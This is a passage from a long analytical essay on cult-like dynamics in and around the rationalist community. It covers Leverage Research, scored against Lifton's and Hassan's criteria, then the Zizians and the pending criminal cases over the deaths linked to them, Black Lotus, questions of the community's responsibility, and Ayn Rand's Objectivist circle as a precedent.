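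They and the critics disagree about how seriously members meant their talk of saving the world. The anonymous post describes a plan to gain power and literally take over American or global government. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who stayed with the group for a couple of months in 2014 writes that members intended to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk and take over the world, and that they worked about 80 hours a week. Hesketh-Rowe says outsiders misread an exercise in long-range planning as something sinister. Members probably disagreed among themselves about this, as they did about nearly everything else.

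The accounts also differ about secrecy. According to the anonymous post, members signed an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything, and one received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects. Another former employee remembers a policy that allowed personal blogs and required permission mainly for publishing the organisation's research. That employee discussed the work freely with two outside partners and a counsellor. The visitor in 2014 saw no secrecy agreement. The rules may have changed over the years, or managers may have applied them unevenly.

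Anders also held an internal inquiry and published its report in 2022. The report attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement and of belonging to a "complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project". Crotteau and Dama, who are now married, both took part in the inquiry and feel that it "whitewashed" what happened. *Threads Roundup* says, apparently based on this inquiry, that three to five of about 45 people (7 to 11 per cent) had extremely negative experiences. That figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because some people with the worst experiences refused to talk to the investigators. Still, it suggests that most members did not have an experience like Curzi's.

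Nearly every witness has some interest in the outcome. Laurenson employed professional fact-checkers, but is a close friend of Dama, gave a toast at the couple's wedding, and took money for the article from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported Leverage. *Threads Roundup* is by someone who used to date Oliver Habryka, who had clashed with people from Leverage while at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It also reports that somebody emailed Leverage's friends and urged them to post positive experiences, though its author thinks many of the resulting comments were honest.

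Many former psychology staff, including critics such as Dama, now work as coaches. This gives them a less obvious interest in believing that the techniques were powerful, even when they think Leverage used them recklessly.

The published research doesn't settle the matter. Cathleen, the former head of operations, has written that many members came away believing they had found groundbreaking theories of how the mind works. The papers Anders has since published contain nothing obviously groundbreaking. He has bet $100, payable to charity, that by October 2032 a paper based mainly on the old research will have at least 100 citations from people who never worked for Leverage.

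### The scores

In the table, "documented" means that named witnesses, or several independent ones, support the point and nobody has seriously rebutted it. "Disputed" means that witnesses contradict one another or that the facts only partly fit the criterion. "Absent" means that it does not appear in any account. The first eight rows are Lifton's criteria and the last four are Hassan's headings.

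| Criterion | Evidence at Leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Shared housing, secrecy between groups, and the request that Barnett avoid a friend. Other members kept outside partners and friends | Documented in some groups |
| Mystical manipulation | Laurenson reports that Anders and the bodywork teacher each boasted of manipulating the other. Most practitioners seem to have been sincere | Disputed |
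| Demand for purity | People avoided colleagues who supposedly carried "objects", but mostly regarded them as infected and not as wicked | Disputed |
| Cult of confession | Staff revealed their private beliefs to trainers who also judged their work | Documented |
| Sacred science | The 2014 visitor heard that Connection Theory had "solved psychology". Hesketh-Rowe says members typically didn't think of it as literally true | Disputed |
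| Loading the language | Private terms such as "intention object", and a theory that had no place for emotion | Documented |
| Doctrine over person | Members trusted belief reports over their own feelings and read distress as a sign of progress | Documented in some groups |
| Dispensing of existence | Many thought that only Leverage could save the world, but nobody denied outsiders a right to live | Absent |
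| Behaviour | Leverage's leaders controlled many members' housing and some members' visas. Members chose their own projects, clothes and partners | Disputed |
| Information | Limits on publishing, deleted web pages, and research that groups hid from one another | Documented |
| Thought | Members worked for hours to change one another's beliefs, but argued about every model | Disputed |
| Emotion | Months of intense fear in 2018, with little evidence that leaders spread it to stop people leaving | Disputed |

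A single score for the whole organisation hides large differences within it. The staff who started Reserve, a cryptocurrency business, would have met few of these criteria, and *Threads Roundup*, whose author worked there, describes it as basically fine. Barnett's subgroup in late 2018 would have met most of them. Brennan also found that some research groups stayed fairly normal to the end while others fell into cycles of abuse. The score depends as much on the period as on the team. Crotteau, who says her "energy body" was severely damaged at Leverage, also remembers the early period as "very, very idyllic".

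Leverage also fits only part of Lifton's definition of a cult, which requires thought reform, a worshipped leader and exploitation from the top. According to the anonymous post, many members thought Anders was one of the best theorists in the world, and his prowess came up constantly. But he shared the title of "master" with three other men, and he evidently could not stop the factions from fighting.

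The evidence on exploitation is mixed. Leverage paid its staff, and no account describes Anders growing rich from them. But he had relationships with employees, and the organisation had no policy on dating within the chain of command. In April 2018 one of these employees discovered that he had secretly begun a romance with another colleague. Anders calls this the worst thing he has done. Many staff believed his romances affected who got the organisation's resources. A woman filed a formal complaint of sexual abuse against another senior man, who denies any wrongdoing and says it was a dispute with an ex-girlfriend, not a coworker. Leverage investigated internally and, according to Anders, found that the man had shown bad judgment.

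Brennan's interviewees were clear that there was no single wrongdoer. In the worst groups, the same people did harm and suffered it. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks from a session she had undergone herself. Lifton's model of manipulation from the top fits this poorly. It seems to have been closer to mutual thought reform, with Anders responsible for setting it up and for continuing after Crotteau's warning.

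### One organisation for everything

About half the members lived in Leverage's building by Lake Merritt, and newcomers felt especially encouraged to live there. Leverage provided meals and transport and handled some members' post. Members mostly dated and made friends inside the group. When a session left somebody in crisis, colleagues looked after them. These arrangements were convenient or kind, but together they left anyone who came to doubt the work with nobody outside it to ask. Brennan reports that some people were helpless when they left.

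Leverage then added long examinations of its members' minds. The anonymous post describes the trainer's role as "manager + therapist", because the trainer both judged a member's performance and treated the member's psychological problems. A member who told the trainer about a fear of failure was therefore also telling their manager. De Lassus's distinction between conduct and conscience is especially relevant here, because the same person supervised both.

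Members also took the effects of the sessions as evidence for the theory behind them. If someone shook or wept after hours of introspection, the technique seemed to have reached something deep and so must be powerful. If the person felt worse the next day, there was more to uncover. By 2018 members had a third explanation, that a colleague had passed something on. None of these explanations allowed for the possibility that the session itself had done harm. An outside therapist might have raised it, but the people closest to the member had all learned the same theory.

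Secrecy made this worse. Groups kept their research from one another, so the steadier groups could not tell the others when they had gone wrong, and frightened groups could imagine that others were sabotaging them. Leverage also disliked firing people, and moved those who were struggling, or hurting others, from group to group. The wider rationalist community contributed unintentionally, because Leverage members who went to its parties ended up apologising for their employer instead of making small talk, and so went less often.

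None of this required anyone to plan a cult. Crotteau recalls the staff repeatedly watching a video called "How to Start a Cult" so that they would recognise the signs. This didn't protect them, perhaps because people watching for a scheming leader can overlook the risks of friends doing therapy on one another.

In 2016 the handbook warned candidates that the techniques appeared to cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia and nightmares, among other effects. By Margaret Singer's test of what people know when they agree, this counts in Leverage's favour. But the warning covered only part of what happened. Dama moved across the country for a startup incubator that soon fell apart, then went to work full-time in the psychology programme, which he thought would be temporary. A participant in Pareto, a programme for effective altruists, comments under the anonymous post that the programme felt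 like a similar experiment, that participants had not consented to one, and that some did not know Leverage was involved.

### Set beside the mainstream

Leverage differs most from the mainstream on confession. Effective altruists may feel guilty about giving too little, but their organisations don't normally require them to explore the guilt with a supervisor. The Center for Applied Rationality mostly tests its techniques on outside volunteers. The difference is almost as clear on information. Leverage limited what its staff could publish, while LessWrong's users openly criticised Connection Theory when Leverage was a year old.

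People in the mainstream also test much of their work against something outside the group. A programmer finds out whether the code runs, and a charity evaluator can compare its estimates with trial results. Leverage's psychology researchers mainly checked their findings against one another's feelings. Their colleagues at Reserve, who had customers and competitors, stayed comparatively sane though they had the same network and founder. The comparison is rough, because steadier people may have chosen the business, but it suggests that the psychology research itself was a large part of the problem.

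Other features of Leverage are common in the mainstream. Berkeley's group houses also combine work, friendship and romance, and Nonlinear's two employees lived with their employers. Jessica Taylor described similar secrecy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The belief that a small group must save the world is at least as strong among AI safety researchers as it was at Leverage, and Leverage and the mainstream shared some funders. The visitor from 2014 rated several organisations on how far they could distort a person's sense of reality, and gave Leverage about 9. None of the others, which included that institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, got more than about 7, which is still high. These ratings are one person's impressions.

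Experienced members of the communities had doubts about Leverage years before Dama joined it in 2017, and some had published them. He joined anyway, partly because he had met a funder from the "PayPal Mafia", a powerful Silicon Valley clique, at a Leverage workshop and concluded that the organisation had legitimate high-level connections.

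## Whether the mainstream is responsible for its offshoots

Leverage Research had an address, a payroll and named funders, so anyone could ask who had vouched for it. The Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, were looser circles of friends, so it is harder to say who should answer for them. Critics who blame the rationalist community may mean that its ideas caused the harm, that it attracted people who were easy to harm, that it failed to warn others and keep dangerous people out, or that it owes something to those who got hurt. Each charge needs different evidence, and the community could be guilty of only one.

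### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer from Alaska and a keen reader of LessWrong, moved to the Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work on AI safety. She went to workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). From 2017 she and some friends lived on boats, including an old tugboat, partly to avoid high rents.

Read (2025), a critic of the rationalists, describes the philosophy LaSota worked out on her blog. She counts every creature that might be sentient as a person, so she sees meat-eating as mass murder. She also holds that the two halves of a brain are separate people, each with its own gender and moral character. According to a blogger whom Read quotes, she thinks that one person in 20 has one good half, one in 400 has two, and everyone else is neutral or evil. This is an unusually literal form of what Lifton calls the demand for purity. Her circle also tried to put one half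 of the brain to sleep at a time. A friend who had experimented with this died by suicide in 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed the practice, while LaSota wrote that the friend had done it incorrectly.

By 2019 LaSota had fallen out with the rationalist institutions. Someone senior at CFAR had told her she would probably do AI safety more harm than good. She and her associates accused CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of discriminating against trans women and ignoring animals, and the institute of using donors' money to cover up sexual misconduct. Read reports the misconduct allegation without endorsing it. That November, LaSota and three others, some in robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a CFAR retreat. Police wrongly believed they were armed and arrested all four. The four then accused CFAR's staff of making a false report and sued the county over their treatment,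 but a court dismissed the lawsuit. After the protest an anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the group a cult and coined the name "Zizians".

Investigators have since linked the circle to six deaths. Two of the dead, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, belonged to it themselves.

| Deaths | What happened | The criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022, California | Curtis Lind, the group's landlord, said that several people stabbed him. He shot two people, and Borhanian died | Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that they provoked Lind to defend himself. The trial is due to start in January 2027 |
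| Richard and Rita Zajko, 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Both died of gunshot wounds at home | Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder in June 2026. She denies any involvement |
| Curtis Lind, 17 January 2025, California | Someone stabbed him to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack | Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with murder |
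| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, 20 January 2025, Vermont | Both died in a gunfight after Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped a car | Teresa Youngblut, the driver, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland. Federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

Zajko is charged with the first-degree murder of her parents, according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). The district attorney says she did not act alone. In court filings, Zajko has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that her mother texted her an apology for their estrangement a few hours before the shooting. Zajko is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland.

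On 28 September 2026 the judge in the Vermont case held the first hearing in more than a year, said she was worried about how efficiently the government was sharing its evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop. They say that agents tried to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" even though the agents knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). A week later the defence questioned the accuracy and candour of the officers' statements (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

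Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader, but the reported charges against her concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstructing an investigation, not any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to the federal gun charge, and the judge has granted her lawyer's request to have her evaluated for fitness to stand trial. Her lawyers say she rejects the term "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Others whom reporters call Zizians also reject the name and do not consider themselves members of a group.

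### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, which borrowed much of its outlook from *Mage: The Ascension*, a tabletop role-playing game. The game was supposed to help members see past social norms and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood it best, which gave him a lot of control over the others. Brennan calls him an "alleged rapist" and reports allegations of sexual boundary violations and of coercing people into taking drugs. The essay includes no reply from Dill.

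One former member thought Dill's view of human nature had done more damage than either. Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men mostly act to get sex and women to get resources for their children. When an outsider was popular, Dill would find or invent ways that person exploited the weak. The member took a long time to trust people again.

Dill also had a way of producing agreement. If a follower objected to something Dill had done, he asked several others what they thought. If three told him he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. This works even when most people disapprove. If each of four followers has a one-in-four chance of siding with the leader, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. The objector hears from that one person and may conclude that everyone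 agrees with the leader.

The camp also did some people good. Dill told a man who had been stuck in a dead-end job for years that he was smart enough to run construction. The man ended up managing a team of a dozen for sixteen hours a day and found he was good at it. Another said he still cherishes experiences he had at the camp when Dill wasn't there.

CFAR later published an account of its own mistakes in dealing with Dill.

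### What Brennan's interviews found

Many academics who study abusive groups treat the beliefs as secondary and look for signs of control, such as sleep deprivation, threats or a manipulative leader. Most of the ten people Brennan interviewed for the 2025 essay insisted this was wrong for their own groups. They said isolation made things worse, but the beliefs were the core of the problem.

In the Zizians' case, Brennan points to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which an agent considers how well others can predict its reasoning. For example, if a blackmailer can predict that someone will never pay, he has no reason to threaten them. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate when threatened.

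That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose giving in to a threat does 10 units of harm and fighting it does 1,000. Always fighting is the better policy only if it deters more than 99 threats in every 100. The policy might deter that many if opponents could read your mind, but a landlord who wants his rent knows nothing about his tenants' decision theory, so it won't deter him.

The second theme was isolation. When Brennan asked how people could tell that their own project wasn't a cult, one interviewee answered, "You leave the house regularly." Several people told Brennan that they could mostly recognise a new Zizian by silence: the person stopped posting online for months, and the next news of them was a report that the police wanted them for murder.

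The third was endless talk about psychology. When Brennan asked people about daily life in their groups, someone from a troubled group remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. People from groups that turned out well, such as Benton House, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when their work can visibly succeed or fail. Long discussions of members' motives can make any small conflict feel important and impossible to solve.

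The pattern is plausible, and the contrast with Benton House somewhat supports it. But Brennan chose the groups knowing how they had turned out, and troubled groups may hold long meetings because they already have conflicts. Black Lotus also fits the pattern poorly, because it had a highly visible success, building a large dome in the desert, while Dill allegedly mistreated its members.

The evidence on the Zizians is the weakest. Brennan calls any account of the group's internal dynamics "inherently speculative", because Brennan had no former members to ask, but then says it is unequivocal that decision theory led the group to violence. No one has shown what the defendants were thinking, and the courts have not yet settled what they did. One of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest has since told an interviewer that they broke off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind.

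Brennan's best example is Snyder. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled him. But Read reports that Snyder and Youngblut applied for a marriage licence two months before Lind's death. He evidently knew at least one person in the circle well, so Brennan's claim that nobody had a chance to coerce him is too strong.

### Did the mainstream cause the harm?

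The case for causation rests on two habits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", or noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. The other is "agency", or pursuing goals even when that means breaking rules. Someone with both habits and a bad theory can do a lot of damage. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Dill convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. On that assumption, almost any sacrifice of their time, money or bodies for his recovery looked worthwhile.

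Read thinks that rationalist training removes a defence most people have against cults, the ability to say "that sounds nuts" and walk away. Rationalists learn instead to answer an argument point by point. Jessica Taylor, who knew some of the Zizians, told Brennan that some people who start thinking for themselves cannot reach very good conclusions. They may then look for someone more reliable than the experts they have rejected, and so outsource their thinking in the way Taylor described.

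The main reply is that a great many people have read the same essays, and almost none of them has been accused of violence. Yudkowsky also warned against this kind of reasoning in the Sequences, where he argued for "ethical injunctions", rules against doing certain terrible things even when you have what looks like a good argument for them. The Zizians added their rule about escalation themselves. Snyder dictated a statement to Yudkowsky from jail, saying he had been a follower but no longer was.

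LaSota and her friends would probably never have met without the rationalist community, but that makes it a cause only in the same weak sense as the harbour where they got to know Lind. A critic who claims more would have to show that the community's ideas make such groups more likely, and the small number of cases can't establish that by itself. The evidence for some influence is better for Black Lotus and the quieter groups, where Dill and others used familiar rationalist arguments to get what they wanted.

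### Attracting vulnerable people

The charge that the community attracts vulnerable people is better supported. Brennan says the promise of a better mind and a part in saving the world appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised or out of work, and struggled to pay for somewhere to sleep in the Bay Area. Transgender people were especially likely to end up in these groups, because their families often cut them off and a small circle could feel like a refuge. A CFAR employee said LaSota sought out isolated and vulnerable trans women in particular.

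Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that the same organisation can be good for one member and terrible for another, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. But vulnerability doesn't explain every case. Bauckholt had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a trader in New York before she cut off her friends in 2023. It also isn't wrong to attract people in trouble, since hospitals and churches do the same. Mike Blume was in trouble when he arrived at Benton House, and he did well there.

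What the community offers people once they arrive matters more. One interviewee thought that early rationalists had helped one another become functional and then "pulled the ladder up behind them", preferring friends who already had stable lives. Brennan isn't sure, because the early years had failures too and the community now supports many people who are struggling. But Brennan accepts that the community oversells itself to newcomers, few of whom will ever get a job in AI safety. This is the fairest part of the charge, because the institutions could easily correct it.

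### Failing to warn or exclude

CFAR's staff had doubts about LaSota before the 2019 protest. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After other staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events.

A critic can argue that the committee should have listened to the person who knew the most, and that CFAR left it to an anonymous website to warn everyone else. The warning had limited effect. Bauckholt became interested in the rationalist community after a CFAR event in 2019, the year of the protest. After the news from Vermont, Taylor wrote that Bauckholt had been "somewhat of a Ziz fan", Read reports.

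In the committee's defence, LaSota had odd theories about the brain at that point, but nobody had accused her circle of killing anyone. The first of the six deaths came three years after the protest. Excluding everyone with odd theories from workshops would also exclude many harmless people, especially among rationalists. Institutions with far more power did no better. Police in Pennsylvania arrested LaSota in January 2023, a court released her on bail, and she failed to appear that December.

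Exclusion may also make a group worse. If isolation makes strange beliefs seem more plausible, shutting someone out of the only community that still argues with them removes a check on those beliefs. Calling their friends a cult also gives them a reason to stop listening. Brennan advises rationalists to stay in touch with people whose groups seem to be going wrong, and to talk to them about ordinary things without making them defend the group. That is sound advice for a friend, but it doesn't settle what an event organiser should do, because the organiser also has to protect the other guests.

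Different people can carry out the two duties. CFAR could refuse to give LaSota a platform, a place to stay and access to impressionable newcomers, while her old friends kept answering her messages. By that standard, CFAR took the right kind of action, but late. CFAR has admitted making mistakes over Dill, which suggests it failed more seriously in his case.

### Owing repair

People sometimes owe help for harm they did not cause. If someone slips on an icy path outside your house, you should probably call an ambulance even if the council was supposed to clear it. The rationalist community has money and many therapists, and it knows better than outsiders what its former members went through. Some of those former members trusted a troubled group partly because it used the community's vocabulary.

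One objection is that a community without a membership roll has nobody who can apologise or pay on its behalf. A LessWrong reader in Warsaw owes nothing for what happened at Burning Man. The Zajkos, Lind and Maland were also outsiders, and nothing rationalists do now would make up for their deaths. Yudkowsky refused to read Snyder's statement because he thought criminals should not be rewarded with an audience, which is a reasonable way to avoid making things worse.

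The duty is easier to assign to particular organisations and people. Leverage offered to pay for its former staff's therapy, and an institution that once welcomed an abuser can do something similar for the people he met there. Brennan mainly asks the rest of the community to stop treating a life outside AI safety as pointless, to be honest with newcomers about their chances, and to talk more about things people shouldn't do, whatever the argument for them.

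### The cultic milieu

The British sociologist Colin Campbell offered a rival explanation in 1972. He noticed that most cults are small and short-lived, but new ones keep appearing. He attributed this to what he called the "cultic milieu", a lasting underground of people interested in ideas that the authorities reject, including fringe science, unorthodox medicine and unfamiliar religions. These ideas often contradict one another, but the people who hold them read the same magazines and attend the same talks because they share a distrust of orthodoxy and think of themselves as seekers. Cults form out of this milieu, and when they collapse, their members return to it and find something else.

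Brennan applied the idea to rationalists in a 2022 essay. Rationalists mostly read economists and historians, not books about flying saucers, but Brennan thinks rationalism attracts the same sort of person as those books do, someone who distrusts authority, wants to work things out for themselves, and enjoys knowing what others don't. Brennan had long been puzzled that people who study clear thinking kept becoming traditional Catholics, joining the alt-right, taking up chakras or trying to summon demons. One would expect this if they came for the unorthodox ideas and not because they were unusually good at reasoning.

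The two explanations make different predictions. If rationalist ideas produce the troubled groups, the groups' strangest beliefs should grow out of the Sequences. If seekers produce them, the beliefs should come from many sources, and members should have tried other unorthodox ideas before they read LessWrong. Black Lotus, with its role-playing game and desert festival, fits the seeker explanation well, as does the energy healer whom a funder introduced to Leverage. The Zizians partly fit both. They took their veganism and anarchism from older movements and some of their imagery from *Star Wars*, but their decision theory is hard to imagine without Yudkowsky.

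The theory is hard to test because almost any change of mind can count as seeking. Testing it would require asking a large number of rationalists what they believed at eighteen and comparing their answers with those of other graduates of the same age. Even if the theory were true, it would not fully clear the community of responsibility. A movement that brings many seekers to the same expensive city, introduces them to one another and tells them that the world is about to end has still made offshoots more likely.

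### Are such groups unusually common?

Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm beyond holding bad opinions. Read's cult-like groups include the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth and the circle around Michael Vassar, whose role Taylor and Scott Alexander dispute. The total depends on how strange a group has to be to count, and on whether its members would agree that it is a group.

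The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many rationalist houses and projects there are. Six would be an alarming 10 per cent if the total were 60, but only 0.3 per cent if it were 2,000.

Killings are easier to count than cults, but even they illustrate the difficulty. Prosecutors attribute four of the six deaths, those of the Zajkos, Lind and Maland, to people they connect with the Zizians. The American murder rate in the 2020s has been roughly 6 per 100,000 people a year. The table shows the expected number of killings from the community over ten years, using two guesses at its size and either the national rate or an invented rate of 1 per 100,000 for people with similar education and income.

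| Assumed size of the community | Killings per 100,000 people a year | Expected in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 (roughly the national rate) | 3 |
| 5,000 | 1 (invented) | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 6 (roughly the national rate) | 30 |
| 50,000 | 1 (invented) | 5 |

Four killings could therefore be eight times the expected number or less than a seventh of it. They also came from one small circle, so they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones, and a single event provides very little evidence about a rate.

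One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder are common elsewhere, but a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more journalists. Rationalists also publish very long accounts of their own quarrels, so their troubled groups are easier to find than those in other communities. But Brennan withheld the names of some groups for privacy, and there may be others that nobody has written about.

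Comparing cities within the movement would avoid some of these problems, since people read the same essays in many of them. One effective altruist has argued that the movement isn't a cult but has enough of the ingredients that someone could make one by adding a bad leader and putting members in a shared house or a small company. The same person thought this had happened far more often in the Bay Area than elsewhere, and more among rationalists than among effective altruists. If so, rents, drugs and local custom may matter as much as the Sequences. The Bay Area has produced many inward-looking groups with no link to rationalism, and Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat centre on the Californian coast, and Circling, a practice in which people discuss their feelings about one another in the moment.

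A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism disputed the pattern and thought looking for cults was a distraction. The employee's main example was FTX, which had few connections to the Bay Area and wasn't much of a cult, but mattered more than all the other cases combined.

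## The Objectivist movement as a precedent

Like the rationalists, the Objectivists built a movement around reason and were then called a cult. In the 1950s and 1960s the novelist Ayn Rand gathered followers in New York around a philosophy she named Objectivism. It taught that reason is the only way to know reality, that people should live for their own happiness, and that unrestricted capitalism is the only moral system. In theory, nobody in the movement believed anything on authority. In 2007 Yudkowsky used the movement as a warning to his readers.

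### Rand's circle and its therapist

Rand left Soviet Russia at 21 and made her name with *The Fountainhead* in 1943. Nathaniel Branden, a student and admirer 25 years younger than her, became the centre of a group that jokingly called itself the Collective. Its members included his future wife Barbara, her cousin Leonard Peikoff, and Alan Greenspan, who later ran the Federal Reserve. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they spent Saturday evenings in Rand's apartment, listening to her explain her philosophy or reading new pages of *Atlas Shrugged*, the novel she published in 1957.

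The novel sold in huge numbers, although critics hated it. In 1958 Branden began lecturing on its philosophy, and the lectures grew into the Nathaniel Branden Institute. The historian Jennifer Burns, who wrote the Rand biography *Goddess of the Market* (2009), describes the business in EconTalk's *Jennifer Burns on Ayn Rand and the Goddess of the Market* (2017). A representative in Chicago or Los Angeles would gather an audience, collect a fee and play the lectures on tape. In New York, Rand sometimes took questions in person. According to a passage from Burns's book quoted by Econlib (2009), she denounced people who asked challenging questions, or had them removed, while the audience applauded. This made Branden uncomfortable because the questioners were paying customers, and he began discouraging her from coming.

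Rand also judged people by their tastes. When a friend said he enjoyed the music of Richard Strauss, she concluded that they could never be real soulmates. Branden later listed the unspoken premises that he and others had passed on to students, which included that Rand was the greatest human being who had ever lived and that nobody could disagree with her on a fundamental issue and still be a consistent individualist. In a passage quoted in Michael Shermer's *The Unlikeliest Cult in History* (1993), he added that it was best not to say most of this aloud, because members had to maintain that they reached their beliefs solely by reason.

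Branden was also a therapist to many of the members, although he lacked proper credentials when he started. He believed that emotions come from ideas, so a neurosis could be cured by finding and correcting the mistaken idea behind it. Leverage's Connection Theory was similar. In practice, the correct ideas were Rand's. A biography by Anne Heller, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, reports that when Branden denounced people to the group, he sometimes revealed what they had told him in therapy. Barbara Branden thought his denunciations did more damage than Rand's because he was "everybody's therapist".

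### The break of 1968

Rand and Branden had begun a love affair in the 1950s, with the consent of both their spouses, and kept it secret from everyone else. In 1968 Rand discovered that he had fallen in love with another woman and had been deceiving Rand about it. She broke with both Brandens and published a statement in her magazine, *The Objectivist*, that accused him of "ugly actions and irrational behavior" in his private life but did not mention her own affair with him. The institute's associate lecturers condemned the couple without knowing what had happened. Barbara Branden mailed a reply, *In Answer to Ayn Rand*, to people on the magazine's list. She wrote that when she read *The Fountainhead* at fifteen, she would not have believed she would one day have to choose between its hero and its author.

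Followers had to take sides without knowing what the quarrel was about. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who had belonged to the circle ten years before the quarrel, gives the harshest account in *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (1972). He says that followers had to sign an oath of loyalty to Rand and promise never to read Branden's future work, and that therapists expelled patients who asked why the two had split. The institute closed, and Burns says that some relatives never spoke to each other again.

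The break also affected people far from New York. In early 1969 David Henderson, an 18-year-old in Winnipeg, bought Branden's lectures on twenty records and played them to local Objectivists for 25 cents a head. Henderson (2017) recalls that the woman who headed the local group wrote to Peikoff to ask whether its members had been immoral to pay. Peikoff answered that they had not, but that Henderson was immoral and they should end all "business and personal relationships" with him. When she phoned to tell him this, Henderson, who had liked her, thought she sounded like a robot reading a script.

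### How good the witnesses are

Rothbard's main claim is that the movement had a public creed that praised independence and reason, and a hidden one that members absorbed as they rose. The hidden creed held that Rand was the greatest person who would ever live and was therefore right about nearly everything. He describes trials of errant members, after which the accused's closest friend usually wrote the letter of expulsion. He also says that smoking was a moral obligation in the movement, and that a leading member once asked him sharply why he didn't smoke, but relented when he said he was allergic.

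Much of this is second-hand, since Rothbard had left by mid-1958, when the lectures were just beginning. Rand's defenders say he invented his charges to get even with Branden, who had accused him of plagiarising her. Flynn (2025), in *Murray Rothbard's Lost Letters on Ayn Rand*, shows that this can't fully explain the charges. In a letter of December 1957, months before the plagiarism accusation, Rothbard was already calling the group "a little cult". He reported that Branden and others had declared Rand the greatest mind since at least Aristotle, and that two of his young friends had caused an uproar by ranking the economist Ludwig von Mises above her.

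But the letters, and Flynn's comparison of them with Rothbard's other writings, also make Rothbard look less reliable. By August 1958 he was trying to cut off the group's supply of converts. In his 1989 retelling of the explosion, one friend named a different person. He based the 1972 essay on a book about how the Communist Party moulded its members, though he had dismissed that book in 1967 because IBM and General Motors demanded the same conformity. That is the usual objection to cult checklists, and he dropped it for a group he disliked. At least one of his anonymous stories, about a member who refused to hand over a tape mocking the leaders, also seems to be about himself. Flynn lists Rothbard's own refusal to surrender such a tape among the causes of his break. *My Break With Branden and the Rand Cult* (Rothbard, 1989) calls the threat of expulsion one of the most powerful ways to control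 a cult's members, but adds that it doesn't always work. It didn't work on Rothbard, who refused to attend his own trial.

Rand told an interviewer, "My following is not a cult. I am not a cult figure." Her defenders today mostly attack the credibility of the witnesses. The Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes her philosophy, complains in New Ideal's *‘Goddess of the Market’ Is Worse than Incompetent* that Burns leans on memoirs by the two Brandens, who admit lying to Rand for years. It also objects that Burns left her doubts about those memoirs to an essay at the back of her book. The Objective Standard's *Goddess of the Market, by Jennifer Burns* calls the couple "Mr. and Mrs. Judas". Locke's milder *Comments on Jennifer Burns’s Goddess of the Market* grants that Burns has many events right but calls the book "fundamentally flawed". Another defender, James Valliant, argues from Rand's private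 journals that Branden created the cultish atmosphere by screening her visitors and letters without her knowledge.

The complaint about the memoirs is fair, and Burns should have put her doubts in the main text. But she also worked for years in Rand's own papers (Burns 2017, *In the Ayn Rand Archive*), and Henderson's story and Rothbard's 1957 letters don't depend on the Brandens. If Valliant is right, Branden deserves more of the blame and Rand less, but that doesn't explain why Peikoff was still telling people whom to shun after Branden had gone.

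Burns's account is more balanced than Rothbard's because she separates the inner circle from the readers. She says people close to Rand could suffer serious psychological harm, and had to suppress their own individuality to support Rand's idea of individualism. The books often helped readers outside that circle. Burns gives the example of a woman she had just met, who planned to be a nurse, read Rand, and became a doctor instead. She thinks people pay too much attention to the "cult in New York" and too little to readers like this woman.

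### Open or closed

Rand died in 1982 and left her estate to Peikoff. In 1989 the movement split again, this time over how to treat people who disagree. David Kelley, an Objectivist philosopher, had given a talk to a libertarian group, and Peikoff's allies objected that this lent moral support to an enemy. Kelley replied that honest people can hold false ideas, so a person can reject an idea without condemning everyone who believes it. He also held that Objectivism is an open system, which later thinkers may extend and correct. Peikoff answered that it is closed, because the name refers to Rand's philosophy, which she had finished.

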